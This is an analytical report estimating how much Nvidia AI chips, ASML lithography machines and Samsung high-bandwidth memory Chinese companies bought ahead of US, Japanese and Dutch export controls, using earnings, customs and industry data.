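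### How many chips arrived

Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of what reached China than the reported orders do. On its November 2023 earnings call, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the newly restricted products sold to China and other affected destinations had consistently made up about 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue "over the past few quarters", according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. In June, Kress had given the same range for China alone, so the other destinations were probably small. Applying the range to the data-centre revenue in Nvidia's *Segment Information* and to the first-quarter figure that Qian gives produces these estimates:

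| Three months ending | Data-centre revenue, $ billion | Estimated sales of the restricted products, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | 4.3 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 30 July 2023 | 10.3 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 29 October 2023 | 14.5 | 2.9–3.6 |
| Total | 29.1 | 5.8–7.3 |

Nvidia thus sold roughly $6 billion to $7 billion of these products in nine months. The total includes complete systems as well as chips, and a small amount for countries other than China, so dividing it by $10,000 would greatly overstate the number of A800s. Even so, the total is several times the $1 billion of A800s in the August report. That report covered only four companies and one kind of chip, and its figure may have left out chips delivered earlier in the year, so it is far too low as a measure of what China received in 2023.

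Nvidia's revenue by country supports the estimate. Sales billed to China and Hong Kong were $4.0 billion in the quarter to 29 October 2023, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier. The $4.0 billion includes gaming and other products, which explains why it is somewhat higher than the estimate for restricted products. It could also miss some Chinese purchases, since the end customer and shipping location may differ from the billing location, as Nvidia warned in a later filing.

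The 3.5-fold increase in China's purchases over a year is weak evidence of a rush to buy before a ban, because Nvidia's total revenue tripled over the same period. China's share of that revenue rose only from 19% to 22%, and it was already 21% in the first half of the fiscal year, mostly before the June leak. If the share had stayed at 21% in the following quarter, China's purchases would have been only about $0.2 billion lower.

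Chinese companies may still have been trying to stockpile, despite the small change in sales. Nvidia had too few chips for all its customers, and it did not prioritize making A800s and H800s in 2023, planning instead to increase sales in 2024. Chinese companies might have bought far more if Nvidia had been willing to supply them. The scale of any attempted stockpiling would appear mainly in unfilled orders, which sales figures do not include.

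The $5 billion of orders for 2024 also looks less extreme beside these sales. If the companies that placed the orders had made all the purchases in the last quarter before the ban, $5 billion would have covered less than five months at that rate. Other buyers made some of those purchases, so the ordered chips would have lasted longer, but probably not much beyond 2024. Large companies that order many months ahead could plausibly have needed all these chips for growth.

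Nvidia's data-centre sales in China fell sharply after October 2023. Its total data-centre revenue was $18.4 billion in the quarter to 28 January 2024, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Fortune reported that China's share was in the mid-single digits. If that means 4% to 6%, sales there were about $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion, including products that remained legal. At China's previous share, they would have been $3.7 billion to $4.6 billion. Nvidia therefore cannot have delivered most of the 2024 orders in that quarter, either under another name or through a late exception.

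### Purchases before the rule and before the leak

Almost all deliveries came before BIS announced the rule. If Nvidia's sales were spread evenly within each quarter and stopped on 23 October, about 37% of the nine-month total came before the leak of 27 June, 59% between the leak and the announcement, and 4% in the six days after the announcement. Even if Nvidia had shipped at three times its usual rate during those six days, they would account for only about 9%.

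The figure of 59% overstates the effect of the leak because it counts deliveries, many of which customers had ordered earlier. If Nvidia typically needed four months to fill an order, nearly everything it delivered before 23 October was ordered before the leak. Companies that ordered directly from Nvidia in response to the Journal's story would mostly have been due to receive their chips in 2024, and the ban stopped those deliveries. Companies that bought from dealers could get chips sooner, but at much higher prices.

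The early buyers may still have had restrictions in mind, since they had already seen the US government cut off the A100. In practice, ordering ahead of other buyers helped them. Tencent, for example, attributed its good supply to being the first to order the H800.

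## Chipmaking tools before the Japanese, Dutch and US controls

Chinese companies have also bought chipmaking machines ahead of restrictions, and they spend more on these machines than on Nvidia's processors. China imported $27.4 billion of chipmaking tools in 2023, 46% more than in 2022, according to Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on different dates, so for months Chinese buyers could still order from one country what another had restricted.

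### What the tools do and why companies stockpile them

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Deposition tools add thin films to the wafer, and etching tools remove the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. A factory repeats these steps many times to build a chip. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking tools, and that only ASML of the Netherlands and Canon and Nikon of Japan can make the machines. The largest suppliers of etching and deposition tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

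The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre (nm) light and print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print much finer lines, but the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China in 2019. Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

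A factory can make advanced chips on DUV machines by forming several fine lines from each line it prints. SemiAnalysis calculated how far this could go. The finest lines in TSMC's 5nm process repeat every 28 nm. If the factory turns each printed line into four, the machine only has to print lines that repeat every 112 nm, with a line width of 56 nm. Engineers measure the difficulty by multiplying this width by the lens's numerical aperture (1.35 for immersion) and dividing by the wavelength:

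56 × 1.35 ÷ 193 = 0.39

The physical limit of the k1 factor for a single exposure is 0.25, so an immersion machine can print this pattern. TSMC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had already used multiple patterning for 7nm chips. Multiple patterning costs more than EUV and takes more machine time per wafer, so a fixed number of machines produces fewer advanced chips.

A stockpiled lithography machine can make chips for many years once installed, whereas a stockpiled accelerator adds only its own computing power. Chipmakers therefore have a stronger reason to stockpile tools before a ban. However, the tools need spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers. Tom's Hardware reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Peter Wennink, a former ASML chief executive, said the company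 could service most of its machines in China, but not with US-origin parts.

Lithography machines are also the hardest tools to replace with Chinese ones. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share in deposition and etching, but that lithography remains one of their weakest areas. A Chinese chipmaker that expects to lose all its foreign suppliers would do best to stockpile lithography machines first.

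### The gaps between the US, Japanese and Dutch controls

The US rule of 7 October 2022 almost immediately restricted American tools and services for advanced chip production in China, but Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell many comparable tools there.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to a US request to impose their own controls, according to the South China Morning Post. On 31 March, Japan announced plans to require licences for 23 types of tool, and the requirement began on 23 July. The Netherlands published its regulation on 30 June and required licences for the more advanced immersion machines from 1 September. It also gave ASML licences to deliver some of these machines until the end of the year.

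After the US rule, Chinese companies had about nine and a half months to buy the Japanese tools that were later restricted and almost eleven months to buy the Dutch ones. Companies with deliveries under ASML's licences had nearly fifteen months.

The allies were slow partly because of their laws. CSIS explains that most of them base export controls on multilateral agreements. Adding an item to the main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Japan and the Netherlands had to use national powers instead, Japan under a 1949 trade law and the Netherlands under a public-security provision in EU law. Neither had an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, which could have covered tools their companies made abroad.

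Japan gave 114 days' formal notice, counting from its March announcement, and the Netherlands gave 63. This was too short for most new orders to arrive, because a chipmaking tool usually arrives six months to a year after it is ordered, according to TechNode (2023). A machine that reached China in November 2023 would normally have been ordered between November 2022 and May 2023, after the US rule but before the Dutch published theirs.

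The gap between allies and the informal warning in January therefore helped buyers more than the Dutch notice period did. Buyers could also guess that the first list of restricted machines would grow. Lu's *US export controls might be rolled out in stages* reported that in March 2023 the research arm of the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES thought controls might come in stages and could eventually cover all immersion machines. Companies that wanted only older, unrestricted machines therefore also had reason to hurry.

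### Chinese customs data

The surge began well before the Dutch rule took effect. Customs data show that China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines between January and July 2023, up 65% on a year earlier (Shen, 2023). Almost all came from ASML, which in January had forecast sales to China of about €2.2 billion ($2.36 billion) for the whole year.

China's tool imports from all countries also rose. They reached nearly $5 billion in June and July, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to AleksandarK's *China Ramps Up Semiconductor Imports Ahead of Export Restrictions*. TechNode reports that third-quarter imports were $8.75 billion, up 93%, and that lithography imports nearly quadrupled. Japan's controls began in July and the Dutch controls in September.

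China's total imports from the Netherlands rose by 29.5% in October, while its trade with the EU was declining, according to the South China Morning Post. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023) quotes the economist Sander Tordoir, who attributed the surge in Dutch imports over the preceding months to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

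In November 2023, China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $762.7 million. Their value was 1,050% higher than that of imports a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. The percentage is so high partly because imports in November 2022 were only about $66 million, the price of one or two advanced machines. The November 2023 total was roughly double the January to July 2023 average of about $370 million a month.

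The 16 machines cost an average of $48 million each. From January to August, China imported $3.2 billion of Dutch chipmaking equipment, which SemiWiki (2023) guesses was over 100 machines, or less than $32 million each. High-end DUV systems cost about $65 million. The machine count for the earlier months is rough, but the difference in average price suggests that Chinese companies were taking delivery of more expensive models as the deadline approached. We would expect this if they were trying to buy the most advanced DUV machines before a ban.

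The Dutch government stopped a few of these shipments. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for 2023 shipments of two of its most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that, weeks before the deadline, US officials had asked ASML to cancel some shipments. As with Nvidia's A800 and H800 in October 2023, buyers could not be sure of receiving everything they had ordered before the published deadline.

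Imports remained high after the deadline. China imported 32 Dutch lithography systems in January and February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports a 256% increase from a year earlier and a 45% fall from the previous quarter. The 45% figure is misleading if it compares two months with three. In that case, imports would have fallen from about 58 machines to 32, but the monthly average would have fallen by only 17%, from about 19 to 16.

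### China's share of toolmakers' sales

ASML's quarterly results are an independent check on the customs data. The table gives China's share of ASML's system sales, which exclude servicing, and the approximate value that this share implies:

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 8% (€0.4bn) | 49% (€1.9bn) | 27% (€1.5bn) |
| April–June | 24% (€1.3bn) | 49% (€2.3bn) | 27% (€1.5bn) |
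| July–September | 46% (€2.4bn) | 47% (€2.8bn) | 42% (€2.3bn) |
| October–December | 39% (€2.2bn) | 27% (€1.9bn) | 36% (€2.7bn) |
| Whole year | 29% (€6.4bn) | 41% (€9.0bn) | 33% (€8.1bn) |

ASML sold less to China in the first quarter of 2024 than in either of the previous two quarters, but China's share of its sales rose to 49% because sales to other countries fell even more.

Other toolmakers also became more dependent on China. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), an edited podcast discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says China's share of the major toolmakers' sales rose from around 30% to the high 40s. At Lam Research, China's share rose from 26% in the second quarter of 2023 to 48% in the third. Tokyo Electron's China share peaked at about 50% in the second quarter of 2024, nearly a year after Japan's controls began. If Chinese companies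 had mainly been trying to beat the Japanese deadline, the peak should have come before July 2023.

According to Patel, buyers at first expected the October 2022 rule to block almost everything, then found many gaps in it and bought as much as they could. SMIC's newer factories, for example, faced few restrictions because the company said they made only older kinds of chip. These gaps gave Chinese companies time to buy American tools, and the allies' delay in adopting controls gave them time to buy Dutch and Japanese ones.

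SEMI, the industry's trade association, puts China's total spending on chipmaking equipment at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. The larger increase came after the Japanese and Dutch deadlines, so those deadlines cannot explain all of the growth.

### Backlogs and older chips

ASML instead attributed the surge to a large backlog of orders from China, which it said it had "underserved" before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. During the global chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML could not make enough machines to meet demand. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it could send the available machines to waiting Chinese customers. Many of these customers made mature chips, the older types used in cars and household appliances, and could use machines that the controls did not cover.

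ASML's sales fit this account well. Its worldwide system sales were about €5.3 billion in both the first and the third quarter of 2023, but sales outside China fell from €4.9 billion to €2.9 billion while sales to China rose by the same amount. ASML was mostly redirecting its output to China. Its January forecast of €2.2 billion in sales to China reflected how many machines it expected to have left for Chinese companies rather than how many they wanted, so it is a poor estimate of what China would have bought without the threat of controls.

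The high sales after January 2024 also support the backlog explanation, since a rush to beat the deadline would have been followed by a much deeper drop. But the sales are also consistent with stockpiling, if buyers expected the next round of controls to cover older machines. In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, for some factories, and in September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licensing requirement for it. According to TrendForce, the current controls ban only the most advanced immersion machines outright and restrict less advanced ones for specific companies. Most Chinese buyers can therefore still buy older machines, but they have good reason to think they might lose access.

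A growing stock of uninstalled machines would be better evidence of stockpiling, because a company that needs a machine for current production has little reason to leave it uninstalled. Greg Allen of CSIS says in the podcast that, according to ASML, its Chinese customers were struggling to install equipment as fast as they acquired it. He estimates that China had bought "three to five years' worth" of equipment and that the purchases in ASML's record 49% quarter were for use in 2025 to 2027. He does not explain how he made the estimate, and some delay in installation is normal when a country is building many factories at once.

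Allen also predicted that Chinese demand would fall within a year or two, whatever the United States did. Patel expected it to last longer because the Chinese government's strategic priorities were driving it. ASML's system sales to China fell by only about 10% in 2025, which is closer to what Patel expected. If China had three to five years' worth of tools by the end of 2024, its companies must have kept adding to the stock at almost the same rate.

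The backlog probably accounts for much of the sudden rise in ASML's sales to China in 2023. It explains less well why the average price of a machine rose as the deadline approached, or why customers kept buying machines faster than they could install them. These facts suggest that a substantial minority of the purchases were for stockpiling, but neither the customs data nor ASML's accounts show how large the stockpile was.

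### How many machines China holds

Some attempts to count the machines directly have produced unreliable figures. In 2023, a report that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 turned out to be based on a mistranslation. An ASML representative said 600 was the company's target for annual production capacity worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

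Shilov (2026) gives a more recent count in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, and identifies 270 of the machines as ASML scanners that can produce 7nm chips. Most of the 343 were probably in use rather than stockpiled. IO+ reported a week later that more than 300 DUV machines were thought to be running in Chinese factories. If the two counts cover the same machines, fewer than 43, or about one in eight, were unused. But IO+ does not specify immersion machines, so the counts may not match.

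Even a few dozen spare machines could matter to particular companies. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, reportedly have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026). This would be stockpiling in the strict sense, but the three-year figure depends on how fast the two companies plan to grow. CXMT had plenty of opportunity to buy machines, since in December 2024 it was Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer and was still not on the US Entity List.

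### New tool controls proposed in 2026

In December 2024, the US tightened its controls on chipmaking tools again but exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands. Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that both countries had resisted US pressure to tighten their own controls, so a gap remained between their controls and those of the US.

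The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. BIS could then apply US controls to foreign machines that contain US technology. The bill would also ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines throughout China. Members introduced it in both houses on 2 April 2026, and it left the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

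The 150 days would be too short for most orders placed after the bill became law, because delivery usually takes six months to a year. Chinese companies would have to order while Congress was still debating. An order placed on the day the bill was introduced would typically arrive between October 2026 and April 2027, so most of any rush the bill caused would not yet appear in ASML's results.

Those results are hard to interpret in any case. In October, ASML (2025) said it expected its China sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 from the very strong levels of the previous two years. China's share fell to about 14% in the second quarter, but ASML now expects about 20% for the year, according to a report in Chinese state media (Zhang, 2026). ASML's total sales have grown so much that this lower share would still be worth about €9 billion, based on the €43 billion to €45 billion in total sales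 that ASML (2026) forecast in July. China bought €8.1 billion of ASML's systems in 2025, plus roughly €1 billion of servicing, so its purchases have hardly fallen in value.

Sales to China would also have to be much higher in the other quarters of 2026 than in the second to reach €9 billion. If the 14% refers to total revenue, sales to China were about €1.3 billion that quarter and would have to average about €2.5 billion in the other three. Sales may have picked up late in the year because Chinese companies feared the MATCH Act. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, instead attributed the strong demand to new factories being built in China, which he said should continue in 2027 and beyond. He had a reason to say so, since evidence of a rush would help the bill's supporters.

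ASML may be unable to supply a large rush of orders anyway. It planned to make about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and customers around the world were competing for them. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. Chinese companies benefited in 2023 because other customers were postponing deliveries, but in 2026 they would have to outbid other customers or wait.

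The ban on servicing would make stockpiled machines less valuable and stockpiled spare parts more valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have spent two years upgrading their existing machines through unofficial channels. Some critics of the bill doubt that a service ban would stop production, because Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy components. Chinese-made replacements would help only a little at first. The leading Chinese developer, Yuliangsheng, expected to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, and its machines still need several years to approach the productivity of ASML's.

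Buyers cannot tell whether or when the US bill to curb ASML's exports will pass. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, later described it as "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, another Chinese state outlet. The longer the dispute lasts, the more machines Chinese companies can order and receive before any new restriction applies.

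## High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into a single accelerator, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for years. A Chinese company that expected to lose its supply therefore had to buy enough HBM for every accelerator it still hoped to build. In 2024 Chinese companies bought very large quantities, mainly from Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimates that China accumulated 13 million stacks, more than half of them during the 29-day notice period for the US control on HBM.

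### Why Chinese chip designers needed foreign memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM, measured in wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, had only recently begun to mass-produce HBM2 when the US control appeared, while Samsung had done so since 2016. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes this delay more to low investment than to earlier export controls. Few customers wanted HBM before the AI boom, and even Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019.

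The generations of HBM differ mainly in speed. Up to HBM3E, every stack has 1,024 data connections to the processor, and each new generation sends data over them faster. In HBM2E, each connection carries about 3.2 gigabits per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes and gives the speed of the whole stack:

1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 410 gigabytes per second

| Generation | Mass production from | Approximate speed per stack, gigabytes per second | Chips that use it |
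|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 260 | Nvidia V100 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 410–460 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 820 | Nvidia H100 and H20 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,200 | Nvidia H200 |

Huawei could build a competitive accelerator with HBM2E, which is slower than HBM3, by using more stacks. Its Ascend 910C has eight stacks, which together provide about 3.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Nvidia's H100 reaches almost the same bandwidth with five stacks of HBM3.

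Samsung was the obvious supplier of HBM to Chinese firms. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reports that Micron had not sold HBM to China since 2023, and that SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for 2024 and almost all for 2025. Samsung was struggling to meet Nvidia's standards for the most advanced HBM, so it had more reason than its rivals to sell older memory to Chinese customers.

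### Purchases from early 2024

Some Chinese companies prepared for export controls on HBM months before they existed. In February 2024, CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make its own HBM, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting such equipment, according to CSIS. Three sources told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and other companies had also been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

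Reuters reported in late July 2024 that a coming package of US controls would probably restrict HBM. On 6 August, Yang and colleagues wrote that US officials planned to announce the package that month, but the officials didn't announce it until 2 December. As with the A800 in 2023, the press was right about the product but wrong about the timing. The delay gave buyers about four more months to place orders.

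The 30% figure covers January to June 2024, so the July reports cannot have caused those purchases. According to AI Frontiers, the US government began signaling the rule about nine months in advance, or around March 2024. If so, buyers could have been reacting to the signals for much of the first half of the year. But the 30% figure doesn't separate stockpiling from growth in Chinese chip production, and it comes from one anonymous source. It is also a share of revenue, so it doesn't show how many memory stacks were bought.

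Demand seems to have been broad. Yang and colleagues' sources mentioned Tencent, satellite manufacturers and the chip design start-up Haawking among the buyers. Most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best available memory and which Huawei was already using in its Ascend chips.

### What the December rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into effect on 2 December but delayed compliance for HBM until 31 December, to give companies notice and time to classify their products. Samsung would have needed little time to classify its HBM, since BIS stated in the same rule that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the new threshold.

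BIS gave HBM its own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 3A090.c, one of the codes that identify controlled goods. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density", meaning a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS took area into account because chip designers could have easily avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

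A licence exception covers some memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. If a stack has an area of roughly 100 square millimetres, the density is about 2.6 for HBM2 and 4.1 for HBM2E. Of the two, only HBM2 can qualify for the exception, which matches CSIS's reading of the rule. SemiAnalysis describes the control as covering anything "more advanced than HBM2E", which wrongly leaves out HBM2E itself, the memory Chinese companies mostly bought.

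The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets strict conditions even for HBM2. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. It must sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, not to a distributor, and ship the memory directly to the site that will package it. The finished chip must generally stay below the US computing limits. Some sellers must also count the stacks that come back inside finished chips, and if more than 1% are missing, they must explain the difference or report it to BIS. Huawei cannot receive memory under the exception, which excludes buyers barred by other US rules.

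Other licence applications for Chinese companies face the usual presumption of denial, but foreign companies with operations in China get a presumption of approval.

The control also excludes memory already packaged with a processor, if the finished product's main function is processing. BIS applies its ordinary limits on AI chips to these products instead. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, with its HBM3, in China, while Huawei could no longer legally buy the same memory for its own accelerators.

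The exclusion created a loophole, which *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) described in April 2025. Patel and colleagues believed CoAsia, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was sending HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday had another company attach the memory to a cheap logic die, apparently with weak solder, and shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues called this "technically allowed". That is debatable, because the buyers intended to take the package apart, so processing was hardly its main function. By September, SemiAnalysis thought this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal.

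### The estimate of 13 million stacks

SemiAnalysis published the total in April 2025 and a more detailed account in September. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them between the announcement and the compliance date. Subtraction gives the other two amounts in this table:

| Source of the HBM | Million stacks |
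|---|---|
| Samsung, before the announcement | 4.4 |
| Samsung, between announcement and compliance | 7.0 |
| Other suppliers and other methods of shipment | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

AI Frontiers splits the same total differently, into 6 million stacks bought from Samsung before the announcement and 7 million bought in the final month, which leaves nothing for other suppliers. It probably subtracted the 7 million from the overall total instead of from Samsung's 11.4 million.

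These figures are for shipments, not unused inventory. SemiAnalysis is also inconsistent about who owned the memory. In April it described all 13 million stacks as Huawei's, but in September it called them China's and wrote that Samsung's Chinese customers had "funneled" their purchases to Huawei. If Baidu, Tencent and others kept some, Huawei had fewer than 13 million.

SemiAnalysis has not publicly explained how it counted the stacks. It used company revenue to track the CoAsia shipments and may have estimated Samsung's direct sales in a similar way. If so, any error in the assumed price would make the count wrong. If the real price was 20% higher, 7 million stacks would become 5.8 million.

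Even if China bought much less HBM than SemiAnalysis estimates, it probably built a stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs. The 910C has twice the memory of the 910B, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, so a 910B should have four stacks. Huawei's 2024 shipments would have used only about 2 million stacks. Other Chinese chip designers used some too, but if SemiAnalysis's estimate is even roughly right, China bought several times as much HBM as it needed that year.

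### Samsung's results and Korean exports

Samsung's accounts do not list its HBM sales to China, but its total memory sales were large enough to make the estimate plausible. AI Frontiers values the final month's 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion (roughly 1.4 trillion won), or at least $143 each. The Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung's memory sales fell by 17% to 19.1 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025, so they had been about 23 trillion won in the fourth quarter of 2024. The 7 million stacks would have made up about 6% of that quarter's memory sales, or 12% at twice the price.

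Samsung's HBM sales are also consistent with a rush to buy before the controls. Samsung reported record fourth-quarter memory revenue in 2024, partly because it sold more HBM. Its HBM sales then fell in the first quarter of 2025, which Samsung blamed on both the US controls and customers waiting for an improved version of HBM3E. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, estimated that Chinese demand for AI chips had dropped after front-loading in the previous quarter, according to Fidelity's *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales*.

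The timing is harder to believe than the revenue. If Samsung shipped 4.4 million stacks to China in the first eleven months of 2024, it averaged 400,000 a month. Shipping 7 million in December would have required more than 17 times that rate. Because a stack of HBM takes months to produce, Samsung would have needed millions of finished or nearly finished stacks on 2 December, the day of the announcement.

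Samsung may well have had the 7 million stacks. It could have expected a last-minute rush from the news since July, and HBM2E had few other buyers by then. Alternatively, the figure may cover a longer period. Patel and colleagues attribute it to the gap between announcement and compliance, but also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". Spread over October to December, 7 million stacks would be about 2.3 million a month, still nearly five times the average of the previous nine months.

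Samsung's total sales in China are a poor guide to its HBM sales there. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that total sales rose by 53.8% in 2024, from 42.2 trillion to 64.9 trillion won, and that analysts widely attributed the growth to HBM stockpiling. If 11.4 million stacks accounted for the whole increase of about $17 billion, each would have cost nearly $1,500, about ten times the minimum price implied by AI Frontiers' figure.

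Higher memory prices are a better explanation. Samsung's average memory price rose by about 63% that year, so its China sales could have grown by half even if it had sold no additional chips. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) attributes the growth to the recovering memory market and China's consumer subsidies. Samsung's China sales also include phones, televisions and displays.

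South Korea's export figures have a similar problem. Its chip exports to China fell by 22.5% in January 2025 and by 31.8% in February, compared with a year earlier. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributes the February fall largely to the HBM restrictions. The reported values imply that exports fell by about $1.6 billion in January and $1.9 billion in February. According to Wang, the global HBM market was worth about $4 billion in 2023, or $330 million a month. If it had tripled by early 2024, Samsung had half of it, and China bought 30% of Samsung's HBM, China would have been spending about $150 million a month on Samsung's HBM, less than a tenth of the fall in either month. Weak demand for ordinary memory probably explains much more of the fall.

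Comparing January with December is more useful, because a rush to beat the deadline would have raised December exports. Chiang and Strom, in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, use a category of exports that includes HBM. Exports in this category from SK Hynix's main factories fell by 29.8% from December to January, or 19.3% after adjusting for working days. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, so Chinese stockpiling is unlikely to explain much of the fall. A similar percentage fall in Samsung's exports would therefore not be good evidence of a rush.

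Korean data may also record some of the memory under the wrong destination. Samsung's distributor could have sent stacks through Taiwan, in which case Korea's figures for exports to China would not include them. Taiwan also receives large amounts of HBM for Nvidia and other customers, because TSMC packages most of the world's AI chips there. This trade helps explain why China and Hong Kong's share of Korean chip exports fell from 61.6% in 2020 to 51.7% by the end of 2024 (*South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments*, The Korea Herald, 2025). China could therefore have stockpiled HBM even as its share of Korea's exports fell.

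Wang gives two other figures that seem to conflict with the estimate. He puts China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20%, lower than the 30% that Reuters' source gave for the first half. A huge rush in December should have raised the share, but Wang was writing shortly after the announcement, so his figure probably leaves out most of the rush.

He also estimates that Chinese AI chips accounted for only 1% of the world's HBM consumption in 2024, which could mean China was storing most of what it bought. But if Huawei's 2 million stacks were 1% of the total, the world would have used 200 million stacks, enough for 40 million H100s. The industry made far fewer accelerators than that. Either the 1% estimate is too low or SemiAnalysis's count of Ascend chips is too high.

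Samsung has neither confirmed nor denied the estimate. It declined to comment to Reuters in August 2024, and in April 2025 it refused to discuss its clients with The Korea Times. After SemiAnalysis published the 13 million figure, a spokesperson told Wccftech that Samsung "strictly complies" with US export regulations. That statement is consistent with the estimate, because direct sales of HBM to most Chinese companies were legal until the compliance date.

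On an earnings call in January 2025, Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, said that the company expected a temporary gap in HBM demand, in addition to the effect of the US controls (Daum's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E*). South Korea's trade ministry had played down the restriction when BIS announced it, saying that Samsung exported some lower-grade HBM to China but that this was a small part of its sales (The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*). The ministry and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because 11.4 million stacks at $143 each would have cost $1.6 billion, less than 3% of Samsung's memory revenue in 2024.

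Samsung's results make a substantial rush at the end of 2024 likely, but they do not show that it amounted to 7 million stacks or that it all took place after 2 December.

### Huawei's die bank

Huawei needed so much memory because it already had a large stock of processor dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei violated US export controls to get them, buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

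One Ascend 910C consists of two of these dies and eight HBM stacks. A 910B has one die and, by the earlier calculation, four stacks. Each die therefore needs four stacks in either product:

2.9 million × 4 = 11.6 million stacks

China's estimated 13 million stacks would have been enough for the whole die bank, with 1.4 million left over. The close match suggests Huawei may have bought memory to match its supply of dies, although both estimates come from SemiAnalysis and may share errors. The match also means much of the buying was front-loading, because Huawei would have needed memory for these dies even if the United States had never restricted it.

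Without the 7 million stacks bought in the final month, China would have had 6 million, enough for only about half of the dies. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the final month's purchases were enough for 875,000 chips. Some chips fail during packaging. If seven in ten worked, as AI Frontiers assumes for future Chinese production, those purchases would have been enough for about 610,000 working accelerators.

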